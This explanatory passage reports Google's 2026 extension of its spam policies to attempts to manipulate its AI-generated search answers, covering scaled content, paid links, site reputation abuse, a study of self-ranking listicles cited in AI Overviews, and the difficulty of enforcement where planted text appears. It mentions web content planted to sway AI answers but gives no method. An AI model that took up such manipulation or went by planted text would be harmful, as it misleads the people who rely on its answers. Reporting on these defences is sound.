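On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies apply to generated answers in its search service, and its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate those answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) notes that this extended existing rules without adding new ones. The policies apply to any site that wants to appear in Google's results, and Google can lower the ranking of a site that breaks them or remove it.

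Google prohibits mass-producing pages mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether people or AI write them. One example it gives is using multiple sites to hide the scale of such content. It also prohibits paid articles and press releases whose links are designed to improve another site's ranking, but a press release without such links does not break that rule.

Google's site reputation policy covers outside material published on a site mainly to benefit from that site's good ranking. Google lists wire and press-release service sites among the examples that do not conflict with the policy. A copy of a release on a newspaper's site might be less protected, depending on why the newspaper hosts it. If Google finds a conflict, it may penalise the page in most of the world, but in the European Economic Area it lets the page rank separately from the rest of the site.

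The policies may be having some effect. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's AI Overviews now cite fewer lists in which a company ranks itself first, and that 83% of the AI answers citing such lists do not mention the company. The May clarification may not have caused the fall in citations, because Google changes its search systems for many reasons.

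Citing a paper from Cornell Tech, Southern (2026) points out in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that enforcement is difficult at the sites where planted text appears. Google also advises site owners on preventing spam by their users. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* that Google extended this advice in October 2026 to tools for publishing shared pages, generated content and web apps.

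Google's policies cover only its own search service, so a page that Google removes can still reach models through Common Crawl or another search index.
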